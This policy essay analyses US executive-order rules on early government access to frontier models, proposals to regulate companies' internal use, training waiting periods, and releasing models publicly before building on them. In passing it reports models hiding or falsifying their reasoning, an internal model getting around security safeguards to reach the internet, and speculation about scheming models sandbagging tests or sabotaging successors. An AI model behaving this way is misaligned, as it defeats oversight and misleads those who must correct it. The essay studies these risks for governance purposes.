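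In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public three weeks before US public sector security teams got Mythos 5.2 on the government cloud. The order describes a different sequence, in which trusted partners get access before everyone else. Officials may well have tested the model before launch, since the order provides for that, but the government was still not the first to use it for defence. Getting to use models for defence first was half of the administration's argument for early access.

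The government's part in choosing users is also narrower in Anthropic's published terms than in CNBC's account of July. As of December, those terms mention a government review only for the highest tier of the company's Cyber Verification Program. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have stepped back from ordinary defensive access since the summer or still have a part in it that is not public.

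### Whether the process is voluntary

In an article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner argues that the government now runs a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. He points to the events of June. The order promised no licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department forced two models off the market. Within another two weeks, OpenAI had agreed to limit a launch it had wanted to open to everyone. On this view, the export controls are a standing threat that any company will remember when it receives a polite request. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, complained at the time that the administration was deciding "company by company" who gets a new model, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

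The administration can reply that its order explicitly rules out licensing, and it has told CNBC that it does not approve releases. The law gives this reply some support. An article in Just Security notes that the order cites no statute that would allow compulsory permits, and predicts that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose them without one. A developer that refused to hand over a model would not break any rule in section 3.

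But the promise limits only what officials may do under section 3, because the clause begins "Nothing in this section". It does not restrain the Commerce Department, whose export controls rest on separate law and did in one day what the order says it does not authorise. A company deciding whether to cooperate has to consider everything the government could do to it, including removing a product from sale, as happened in June.

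Conner goes further and writes that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests. The evidence for that is weaker. Transformer traced the June directive to a jailbreak report, not to any refusal by Anthropic, though it also raised the possibility that the aim was to crush a company the administration disliked. Anthropic and the administration were already in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". Officials could have had both a real security concern and a grudge. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He proposes that Congress give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

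Opposition has also come from the right. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May that the government needed no new legal authority, because CAISI already tested models before release by agreement and companies could give it those with new capabilities a few weeks early. It warned that a regulatory choke point built with good intentions would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. The order does add a classified threshold, a central role for the NSA and a government say in who the early users are, none of which CAISI's agreements obviously provided. The threshold and the NSA's role could improve the testing. The say over early users is the power that most worried the institute, because political pressure can influence a choice between applicants more easily than a test score.

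### Secret rules

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If developers knew the exact tests, they could train a model to score just below the threshold without making it any safer, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks the NSA considers most serious. Neither reason applies to the procedures that determine which agencies receive a model, how long they take, what they may do with it, and how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. The order makes the same distinction, calling for a "classified" benchmarking process but not using that word for the framework for working with developers.

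Large developers have read the framework, but their smaller competitors and the public have not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right called for the framework's publication in September, and that open-source developers had largely been absent from the preview. A large company can plan a launch around the rules, while a newcomer whose model turns out to be covered would learn them only on joining the scheme.

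Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner gives the example of an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out its Democratic counterpart. Nobody has reported such a case, and it would be hard to defend given the order's stated purpose for trusted partners, which is secure innovation and stronger critical infrastructure. But under the present arrangement, outsiders might not know it had happened. Several senators have written to the administration asking for critical information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. The White House had still not released the framework in early September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

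The reported exemption for open weights is harder to justify than the secrecy. A threshold based on capability would already let weaker models through, so a blanket exemption matters only for open models strong enough to cross it. An early look would be most useful for those models, because the developer cannot recall them after release. The exemption therefore can't be defended on the grounds that open models are less capable than the best closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note they are. A better, practical defence is that many leading open models come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to give the NSA their work in advance. That would explain a low expectation of compliance abroad, but it is no reason to exempt American developers of open models.

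### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The order gives the NSA a part in writing the benchmark and makes its director responsible for the resulting determination. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside to catch mistakes. If the NSA set the threshold too low, it would hold up models that pose little danger, while too high a threshold would let a dangerous model go to partners and then to the public without any special review. Officials may choose to show developers the assessments of their models, but developers have no neutral expert to appeal to.

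Few bodies know as much about cyberattacks as the NSA, and its director must consult the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and the president's science adviser. But consultation within one administration is a weak check, particularly when the agency has interests of its own. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it could use a model that finds unknown flaws, and it might prefer to keep some of those flaws unrepaired. The order says that access should be subject to appropriate requirements on "use" and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the unpublished framework.

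The Federation proposes two changes that would keep the order's structure. The first would bring in federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These non-profit bodies, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by MITRE, work for government agencies under long-term agreements. They would assess the evaluation standards, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services, divides the work in a similar way. Under the second change, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs.

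An extra assessor would add expense and delay, and 30 days is already short. The Federation answers that these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and qualified staff. It also stresses that their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. This makes them independent of the companies, but they would still depend on the government because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and pays for much of their work. They could catch a technical error in the benchmark, but they would find it hard to resist political pressure over a particular designation.

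Published criteria would probably be more useful and have fewer drawbacks. They would reveal nothing about the tests, and a rural hospital or a small security firm could see whether it qualified. If the government also published the list of partners, journalists and members of Congress could compare it with the criteria. If it kept the list private, it could at least let an inspector make the comparison. An applicant that officials unfairly rejected could complain but not sue, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

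### Allied testers

UK AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, has tested leading companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed body of its kind. According to Stan, a senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted models held back from the institute because the developers are American, and that it had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. The official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the institute did not test before release, so if the policy did apply to every earlier model, US tests of those models must have finished early enough for the British ones to go ahead.

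A short wait to close holes in American systems would be reasonable, and any government in the same position would be tempted to ask for one. The harm depends on whether the two governments test in sequence or at the same time. If British testers have to wait for the Americans to finish and the company keeps its launch date, they have less time to test, possibly none, and the model reaches customers after fewer independent checks. Testing in parallel would avoid this. It would also provide the outside comparison for the NSA's judgement that the Federation of American Scientists wants, from experts whom the US government neither employs nor pays. The US would have to trust British officials with a model before American networks are fully patched, but the two countries' intelligence services already share far more sensitive material than that.

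A minister's lobbying won the October reversal, which restored the institute's access after a few weeks, but another dispute could end it just as quickly. Britain has no legal right to test American models, so its testers depend on the developer's consent and now also on the White House's tolerance. By the time access returned, some American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1, and the institute had missed the chance to examine it before release.

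## The case for rules on companies' own use

Executive Order 14409 gives the government early access only to models that developers plan to release. People who want rules on internal deployment argue that oversight tied to release starts too late, because the first consequential use of a powerful model happens inside the company that built it.

### Why release is a late point to check

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that a powerful AI model can endanger people other than its users before its public release. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it in secret, and the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside machines. At the time, leading companies' safety policies and much of METR's own work concentrated on testing models before public release. METR compared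 this to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which work because those products mainly endanger their users, and nobody uses them until they go on sale.

The risk of theft starts as soon as the weights exist. A company can stop customers misusing a model by closing the API, and staff by switching the model off, but the weights can still be stolen when nobody is using them. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and not to build models that their safeguards could not handle. At a minimum, companies should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. METR also asked for better internal monitoring, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and published policies on how a company decides to go ahead. It still considered testing before release necessary, but not sufficient.

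Three months later, Stix and colleagues explained for Apollo Research why a model might have weaker safeguards inside the company than outside it. Companies add safeguards for customers partly to protect their reputation and sell a reliable product. They have less reason to add them for their own staff, especially as safeguards often make a model less capable. A model that does research also needs permissions that no customer would give it. It may have to read the company's code, write software for the next model, and run experiments on large numbers of chips. Without firm limits, it could alter the systems meant to monitor it.

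Automated AI research, the use of AI models to develop further models, could make these risks grow quickly, because each improved model could be better at helping to build the next. Stix and colleagues worry that a scheming model, one that covertly pursues its own goals, could plant flaws in its successors that people would struggle to find. They also worry that a small group inside a company could build up a large, secret advantage and use it to overthrow an elected government.

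Much of this was speculative in April 2025, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that there was no public evidence about what companies let their internal models do. The evidence that models speed up the development of their successors is now better. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR's figure is more relevant because it concerns how fast the models themselves improve. Neither figure is evidence that a model has schemed or that anyone has tried to seize power.

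Other industries have rules that apply before a product goes on sale. In the United States, a manufacturer needs a special certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to test-fly a new aircraft, and may not fly it over densely populated areas. A test reactor needs a permit before construction and a licence before operation. Stix and colleagues consider pathogens and new chemicals closer comparisons to AI, because their harm can spread further and is harder to reverse. These precedents support checking a model before its first use, but they don't show what the check should be. Aviation inspectors have decades of evidence about why aircraft crash, but nobody has a comparable record for AI models that do research.

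### A decision before staff get the model

Apollo's proposal would require a company to make a formal decision before deploying a model internally. A team of technical and governance staff would test the model for dangerous capabilities, scheming, and the ability to evade the company's controls. The team would report its results and proposed restrictions to a separate oversight board, which would decide whether anyone could use the model. If the board approved, it would issue a usage policy saying which employees and AI systems could use the model, and for what. For example, the board might give a security research team full access and a sales team none.

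The limits would tighten as models became more capable. Stix and colleagues suggest capping the share of critical code that a model may write on its own, and requiring more than one person to authorise certain uses, as the US Air Force does with nuclear weapons. The board could review usage daily and audit permissions after a near miss. Before internal use began, the company would write a system card for the staff involved and for selected government agencies. The company and the government would agree on emergency plans that set out how to contain a serious failure and who could order a remedy.

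The board would need to be independent for this to work. Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts to employees, and suggest that government officials could fill the role once models raise national security concerns. But a company that appoints the experts may also be able to remove them. Stix and colleagues cite what happened to OpenAI's previous board as a warning. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left.

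Testing is also least reliable for a scheming model, which could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills to avoid restrictions. Stix and colleagues therefore expect that companies will eventually have to assume such a model has passed their tests, and check whether their controls would still work.

A company can apply these checks only to models it keeps track of. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article on protecting internal models, lists several kinds that need tracking, including models built only to monitor other models, helpful-only versions, and models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. A variant of a public model that a small team uses for research may never be evaluated. The article proposes a full inventory and an automated process to decide which models need thorough testing, based on their abilities, their access to company systems,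 and what a thief could do with them.

The article also recommends that a company's riskiest internal models have better security than its best public model. According to the article, leading companies can probably keep out criminal gangs but not well-resourced states. Stronger security would make daily work slower and less pleasant, and the article warns that companies will not adopt a design that ignores this. It recommends asking staff what they could tolerate before deciding on the controls.

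### What companies would disclose

METR and Apollo differ on how much the public should know. METR argued that people have a right to know about risks that companies impose on them without their consent. Stix and colleagues at Apollo would give details to selected staff and government agencies but only an outline to the public, partly to avoid encouraging rivals to race. Charnock and colleagues are more specific, listing what a company should report about the models it uses for privileged work and what it might reasonably want to hold back.

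| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Why a company might object |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research; the share of internal computing spent running them | Rivals could learn about a new model or a change of strategy |
| Usage | The models' tasks; how long they work without human direction; how many changes to the training system an expert reviews | Rivals could copy its methods, and limited human review could look bad |
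| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and human approval; attempts to defeat the safeguards; results of misalignment tests | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could learn what to evade |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | The answers could expose weak internal processes |

The company would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or to outside evaluators such as METR. It might tell the public that its models generate training data, but tell only the evaluator which training systems they work on and how independently. It would report after any significant change in how it uses its models, and at least every 90 days. If it could not answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would have it answer four questions first: which behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from public ones,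 what safeguards the internal models have, and how many changes to the training system a human expert reviews.

This division largely resolves the objection about trade secrets. The share of computing that a company uses for internal models is the hardest item to publish, because a sudden rise could reveal a new project and push rivals to speed up their own. The company could publish a rough figure and give the regulator the exact one in confidence. Confidentiality does less to protect a company from embarrassment, since the regulator may object to what it reads. Charnock and colleagues accept this but argue that the company is better off finding a weakness before it causes an incident.

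They do not estimate how much money or staff time reporting would take. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company draws up its inventory. Later reports could reuse test results and the confidential summaries that California and New York require, and could be short if little had changed. That seems plausible for companies that already publish system cards of several hundred pages, though some tests of AI research ability are expensive to run and the best models score close to the maximum.

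The bigger problem is that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a report is true. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can later hold their published statements against them. But this deters a company only if someone is likely to discover that a statement is false. Researchers and customers can check what a company says about a public model, but a regulator would need inspectors with access to the company's systems to check claims about an unreleased one.

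### The waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such inspectors in September 2026, but his plans earlier that year had focused on the release of models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he proposed a system based on the FAA. He wanted outside bodies to test powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and he wanted the government to be able to block their deployment. In September, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

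The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed similar powers over what companies do internally. It set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of progress. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step. The evaluators, which Amodei had also proposed in the September essay, would have roughly the same access as an employee, so they could check whether safety practices worked as the company described. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

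The speed limit, the most unusual part of Amodei's plan, is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He does not object to using AI for routine development work, such as writing code to filter data, which companies have long done. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his proposal for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

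Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Staff can still use it for safety and security work, and Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

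Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every 75 days, about as often as Anthropic has been releasing new versions of Fable. With a 14-day wait, its capability researchers would have to use the previous model about a fifth of the time, and with a 60-day wait, four-fifths of the time. With a 90-day wait, they would always be at least one model behind, because each new model would be finished before the wait for the last one ended.

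During the wait, evaluators could examine a model before it helped build the next one. Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged in internal use, after its 24-hour review, so a longer wait would probably reveal more if staff used the model for other work, which Anthropic's rule allows.

The rule would leave several risks in place. A thief could steal the model on the first day, and an employee could misuse it for something other than AI research. A scheming model could still sabotage safety research, which is one of the things Stix and colleagues fear. Some work would also be hard to classify. Software that runs a model more cheaply saves customers money, but it also lets researchers run more experiments. Because the wait begins after training, the rule may not cover unfinished versions, which can already be useful, as Mythos Preview was to Anthropic's staff. The wait also wouldn't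 give the public access to the model, so some critics want to amend the rule to require public release first.

The biggest limitation is that companies can continue their research with the previous model. Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

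*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because each new model has to wait in turn. Since both estimates rely on the same model, their broad agreement does not confirm that the model is right. But if they are even roughly correct, the wait would add much less time than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in September.

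Amodei also announced in the November essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

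That is a good reason not to count the delay as a slowdown in AI progress, but Anthropic also wanted the time for security and alignment work. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Still, the timing fits METR's 2025 argument, since fixing security before training protects the weights from the moment they exist.

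### Who would have to wait, and when

A waiting period needs a definition of a new model. Companies keep training and adjusting their models, so it may not be obvious when one becomes another. If the wait applied only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could avoid it by making a series of updates, each too small to count. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that completed a wait, so that small gains would add up. Charnock and colleagues propose a fixed 90-day limit for reporting, as well as reports after significant changes, because reporting rules have the same problem.

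Regulators would also need a measure of capability. Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new yardstick based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This could help compare models after pretraining, but a model can gain important skills in later training without getting better at predicting text. A regulator would need to test for those skills too, especially the ability to do AI research. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, and an agency could revise it as the tests improved.

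A company that waits alone also loses ground to its competitors. Amodei called the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In June, Anthropic had said it would support a pause only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, while Anthropic has adopted 14, which suggests how long the company thinks it can wait on its own.

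Companies do sometimes slow down without a law. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. But a company has a stronger reason to stop after an incident than before one. A law that bound every leading US developer would remove most of the disadvantage of slowing down relative to US rivals, though Chinese developers could keep going. Parekh reports Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. By Lifland's estimates, the longer wait could use up a large part of that lead.

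Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the competition with China. He supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a coordinated slowdown as an extremely complex form of arms control. Any international agreement would require checking how companies use their own models, and a domestic waiting period would at least give regulators practice at that.

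Some critics suspect Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to benefit themselves, for instance by making compliance too costly for smaller rivals. After Anthropic called in June for a conditional pause, Scientific American noted that the company had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics saw its warnings as business strategy. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn accusations of capture.

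Parts of Amodei's plan fit poorly with the charge that the industry is seeking protection. According to Parekh, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A waiting period would also slow the leaders more than companies still catching up, whose models might not be advanced enough to trigger it. Amodei also opposes a broad federal ban on stricter state laws and does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits, whereas an industry seeking protection would usually ask for both. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's passages on these two points with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

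A newcomer that reached the frontier would have to pay for audits and accommodate evaluators while earning far less than Anthropic or OpenAI. Existing companies would also know the most about where to set the capability threshold, and could argue for one that their own models fell just below. A public agency would therefore have to set the threshold, using tests that the companies did not control.

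## The case for releasing models before companies build on them

Amodei's waiting period would not require a company to let the public use its new model. Two days after his November essay, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel proposed an amendment in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), arguing that no model should help build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. People who hold this view see a danger in the internal-public gap itself, which is the difference between the best model a company uses itself and the best one the public can use.

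### How the 90-day rule would work

Patel wants the rule to bind the whole industry. Companies would not have to release every model, and before releasing one they could take time to make it honest and to build filters and monitors against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Patel also accepts that the public version might refuse to do frontier AI research, because otherwise foreign rivals could use it to improve their own models while American companies were still waiting.

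In his example, Anthropic could not use Mythos for AI research unless Fable had also been available to the public. If the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June counts as the public release, the rule would have barred the use of Mythos for capability research until at least 7 September, 195 days after staff began using it widely on 24 February. A plain 90-day wait from 24 February would have ended on 25 May.

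The rule would also reverse the usual order of access. If a company released a stronger model every 75 days, its customers would always have a newer model than its own capability researchers could use.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, published eight days before Patel's essay, Brinton proposed a simpler rule, under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal research and development. Brinton does not expect this to slow AI enough by itself, but thinks it would protect companies' revenue and the US lead over China. However, the rule sets no minimum period between release and internal use, so a company could release a model and start building with it the same day.

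Until this autumn, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that models as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of years away at most. If progress speeds up that much, a public model three months behind the internal one will be much further behind in ability than it would be today.

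Patel also expects the delay before release to grow. Releasing a model takes work that doesn't advance research, such as building filters, making arrangements with cloud providers, and training the model to design slides. Each release may also anger workers who fear for their jobs, and so invite government action. A company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first also has less reason to care about today's sales. Patel cites a leaked investor letter in which Situational Awareness says that Anthropic's own use makes up about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. Situational Awareness estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

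Those figures suggest where Anthropic's priorities lie, but not that it will stop selling its best models. Customers help pay for the computing that research needs, and Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November. Still, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. The options under debate included keeping future frontier models for internal use only and no longer training new ones.

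### Too dangerous to release, too dangerous to build with

Patel's main argument is a reply to people who would keep the strongest models inside. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Building a successor is a more dangerous use of a model than serving the public.
2. The problems a company must solve to release a model safely are a subset of those it must solve before the model can safely build a successor.
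3. A company that cannot safely release a model therefore cannot safely build with it either.

The first premise is plausible for models that do research with little human involvement. Patel fears that untrustworthy agents in a data centre could poison the training data for the next model, or leave hidden openings in the closed environments meant to contain it. The next model could then do everything people feared from the current one, and more. The premise is weaker for a model that only suggests code to an engineer, who may reject it.

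The second premise is hard to defend for a model that is well behaved but useful to criminals. Suppose a model is honest and has no goals of its own, but it can help make a dangerous pathogen, and its developer can't reliably stop strangers from getting around its refusals. A few hundred vetted researchers could still use it to improve training code, with much less risk than a public release. Patel compares keeping a model internal to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because it is too dangerous for the park, but the danger from this model depends mainly on who is giving it instructions.

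Patel argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping with a bioweapon, nobody should trust them to catch rogue agents in its data centre. The two jobs only partly overlap. A public monitor has to find a few malicious people among millions of conversations, without holding up everyone else. An internal monitor can send far more work to a person for review, because staff will tolerate delays that customers would not. But it also has to watch agents that have more permissions and may be trying to mislead it. Mills' sources said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it.

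A company with such a model might be able to release it with biology blocked, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5, instead of releasing it in full or shelving it.

Another difficulty for the premise is that a closely supervised model could be unfit for release and still fairly safe to use in research. Suppose a model sometimes cheats on its tasks, but only fifty engineers use it, and they read every line of its code before running it. Members of the public would not check its work so carefully. Such supervision works only while people can check everything. The research that worries Patel involves large numbers of agents working faster than anyone can read, and a company in a race would be tempted to check a little less each month.

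The subset premise is therefore false as a general rule, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on a company that withholds a model and still builds with it. The company should have to say which safeguard is missing and why internal use doesn't require it. The risk that a stranger might make a pathogen could be an acceptable answer, but doubt about whether the model gives its developers truthful answers could not. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, since a spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

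Even if both premises were true, they would justify requiring only that the company make a model safe enough to release before building with it. Patel needs a further reason to require the release itself. One is that outsiders can't easily check a company's claim that a model is ready. A company that releases the model stakes its reputation on that claim, and millions of users may then find faults that its testers missed.

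AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found Patel's essay very convincing overall but doubted that 90 trouble-free days of public use would be strong evidence that a model is safe for self-improvement. This doubt is reasonable because customers don't give a model access to the systems that train its successor, and Patel concedes that the public version might refuse frontier AI research altogether. A model that would sabotage its successor might therefore do nothing suspicious in public. So 90 days without trouble would be a much weaker reason to let a model into research than widespread cheating or deception would be to keep it out.

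### The argument against secrecy

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025 and written by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, made an earlier case against a large gap between internal and public AI capabilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo guessed that companies already had a new capability for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition or a government shutdown.

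A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the most powerful system in the world was trustworthy. Kokotajlo worries most about flaws that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. If such a system also had wide permissions, one failure could be catastrophic, and a small, hurried team with a stake in the project would be likely to miss it. He estimated that openness could put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into studying the models and checking the company's safety arguments. Openness would also make it harder for a small group to use AGI to seize power.

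Kokotajlo once thought openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would find out what was happening even if the American public did not. He points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

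In the summer of 2026, another AI Futures essay, *Beware delaying public deployment*, turned this into an argument about when to release models. It describes AI development as a loop in which a company uses a model internally to build a stronger one, releases the stronger one, and, if nothing terrible happens, uses that one internally too. A model capable of taking over the world might act only after its release, but its goals would depend on the earlier model that built it, so by then it would probably be too late to intervene. A company that tests a model for months before release, while already using it for research, is therefore doing its most careful check at the wrong stage.

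The essay concludes that companies and governments should not delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It raises the same concern about laws that set safety conditions for release, since these could hold back the public version without restricting the internal one. For models that can almost or fully automate AI research, it favors public release before companies use them for that research, which is close to Patel's rule. It describes its advice as tentative.

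Both arguments treat public awareness as a safety measure. People can dismiss a company's report about a powerful model as hype, but that is harder once they have used the model. According to the essay, giving a model to only a few partners therefore misses most of the benefit. But events in 2026 suggest that governments, at least, can react to a model the public can't use. Executive Order 14409 came while only selected organisations had Mythos Preview. However, Anthropic had publicly announced that model, which a company wouldn't do if it wanted to keep a model secret.

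### Misuse and help for rivals

A small gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. The AI Futures essay concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but says the effect over one to five years is unclear. Gradual releases let society learn about each danger while it is still small, and let more defenders use the models. A long delay followed by a sudden release could leave everyone less prepared. The essay adds that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than hacking, but that a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without depriving many defenders of help.

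Its judgement of Mythos is less convincing. It tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. Mythos may not have posed that risk, but a model can do a great deal of damage without causing a global catastrophe. An immediate release would have let criminals use it to look for the same software flaws that Project Glasswing's partners were finding.

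Public filters may also fail to cover a skill that nobody expected the model to have. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed a joint statement by US security agencies on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight large technology companies and the government were urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz was still waiting for the details, but warned that AI will gain abilities nobody considered in advance, and that some could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. Patel's rule would let a company hold back a model once it knew about such an ability. The rule would not help if the company discovered the ability only after release, because adding a filter then would not undo the harm.

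A public model can also help competitors. The AI Futures essay calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release, because other developers can use a model for their own research or train their models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Patel's suggested refusals would block direct requests for help with frontier AI research but would do less against distillation, since good answers to ordinary maths and coding questions are also useful for training. Fable 5's filters are meant to detect attempts to copy the model, but a patient rival can spread its questions over many accounts to make them harder to spot.

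Kokotajlo's point about spies doesn't answer this objection, because a foreign government that learns a strong model exists still can't run it, whereas a company's customers can. American companies also have no intelligence service to tell them what their domestic rivals are building. Patel's rule could also put the companies it binds at a disadvantage, because a Chinese developer could start learning from the model on the first of the 90 days.

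How much this matters depends on what the leading company would do with its lead. If it would use the extra months for safety work, helping rivals catch up makes everyone less safe. A shorter lead does less harm if the company would only build its next model sooner, and may even reduce its power. Amodei wants to slow down but rules out letting authoritarian states build AI first, so he has reason to worry about anything that helps Chinese developers.

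### Pressure to ship, and what counts as a release

Patel's rule would also give companies a stronger reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready, although Patel says they should take the time they need. Under Amodei's proposal, the wait begins after training, so a company that spends an extra two weeks improving its biology filter loses only two weeks of sales. Under Patel's rule, the company would also have to wait two weeks longer to use the model in its research. A separate minimum testing period before release, or an outside body that had to approve the safeguards, would reduce the pressure to release early.

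A company could also meet the rule with a release that reveals little. It might charge a prohibitive price, set very low usage limits, or offer the model only inside a narrow product. The rule would have to specify how many people could use the model, and for what.

Even an honestly released model may differ from the one staff use. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, quotes the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that companies have often not deployed safeguards on their internal models. If only the public version has filters, 90 days of public use tests the model with its filters, while the company builds with the unfiltered model. For example, an older model handles biology questions for Fable 5, so users don't learn how Fable itself would have answered them. Patel's own example allows this difference, because the release of Fable permits the use of Mythos.

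The public and internal versions would have to differ somewhat, because Patel also wants strong public safeguards. The rule could still require them to have the same weights, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do. If staff then trained the internal version further, a regulator would again have to decide when it counted as a new model.

### Proposals that stop short of public release

Kokotajlo himself recommended less than a full release. Companies would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored API access to every model still in internal use, so that the researchers could attack its safeguards and study its alignment. Companies would also publish their best internal scores and maintain an up-to-date public explanation of why they believe the models are safe. Employees could publicly criticise that explanation without asking permission.

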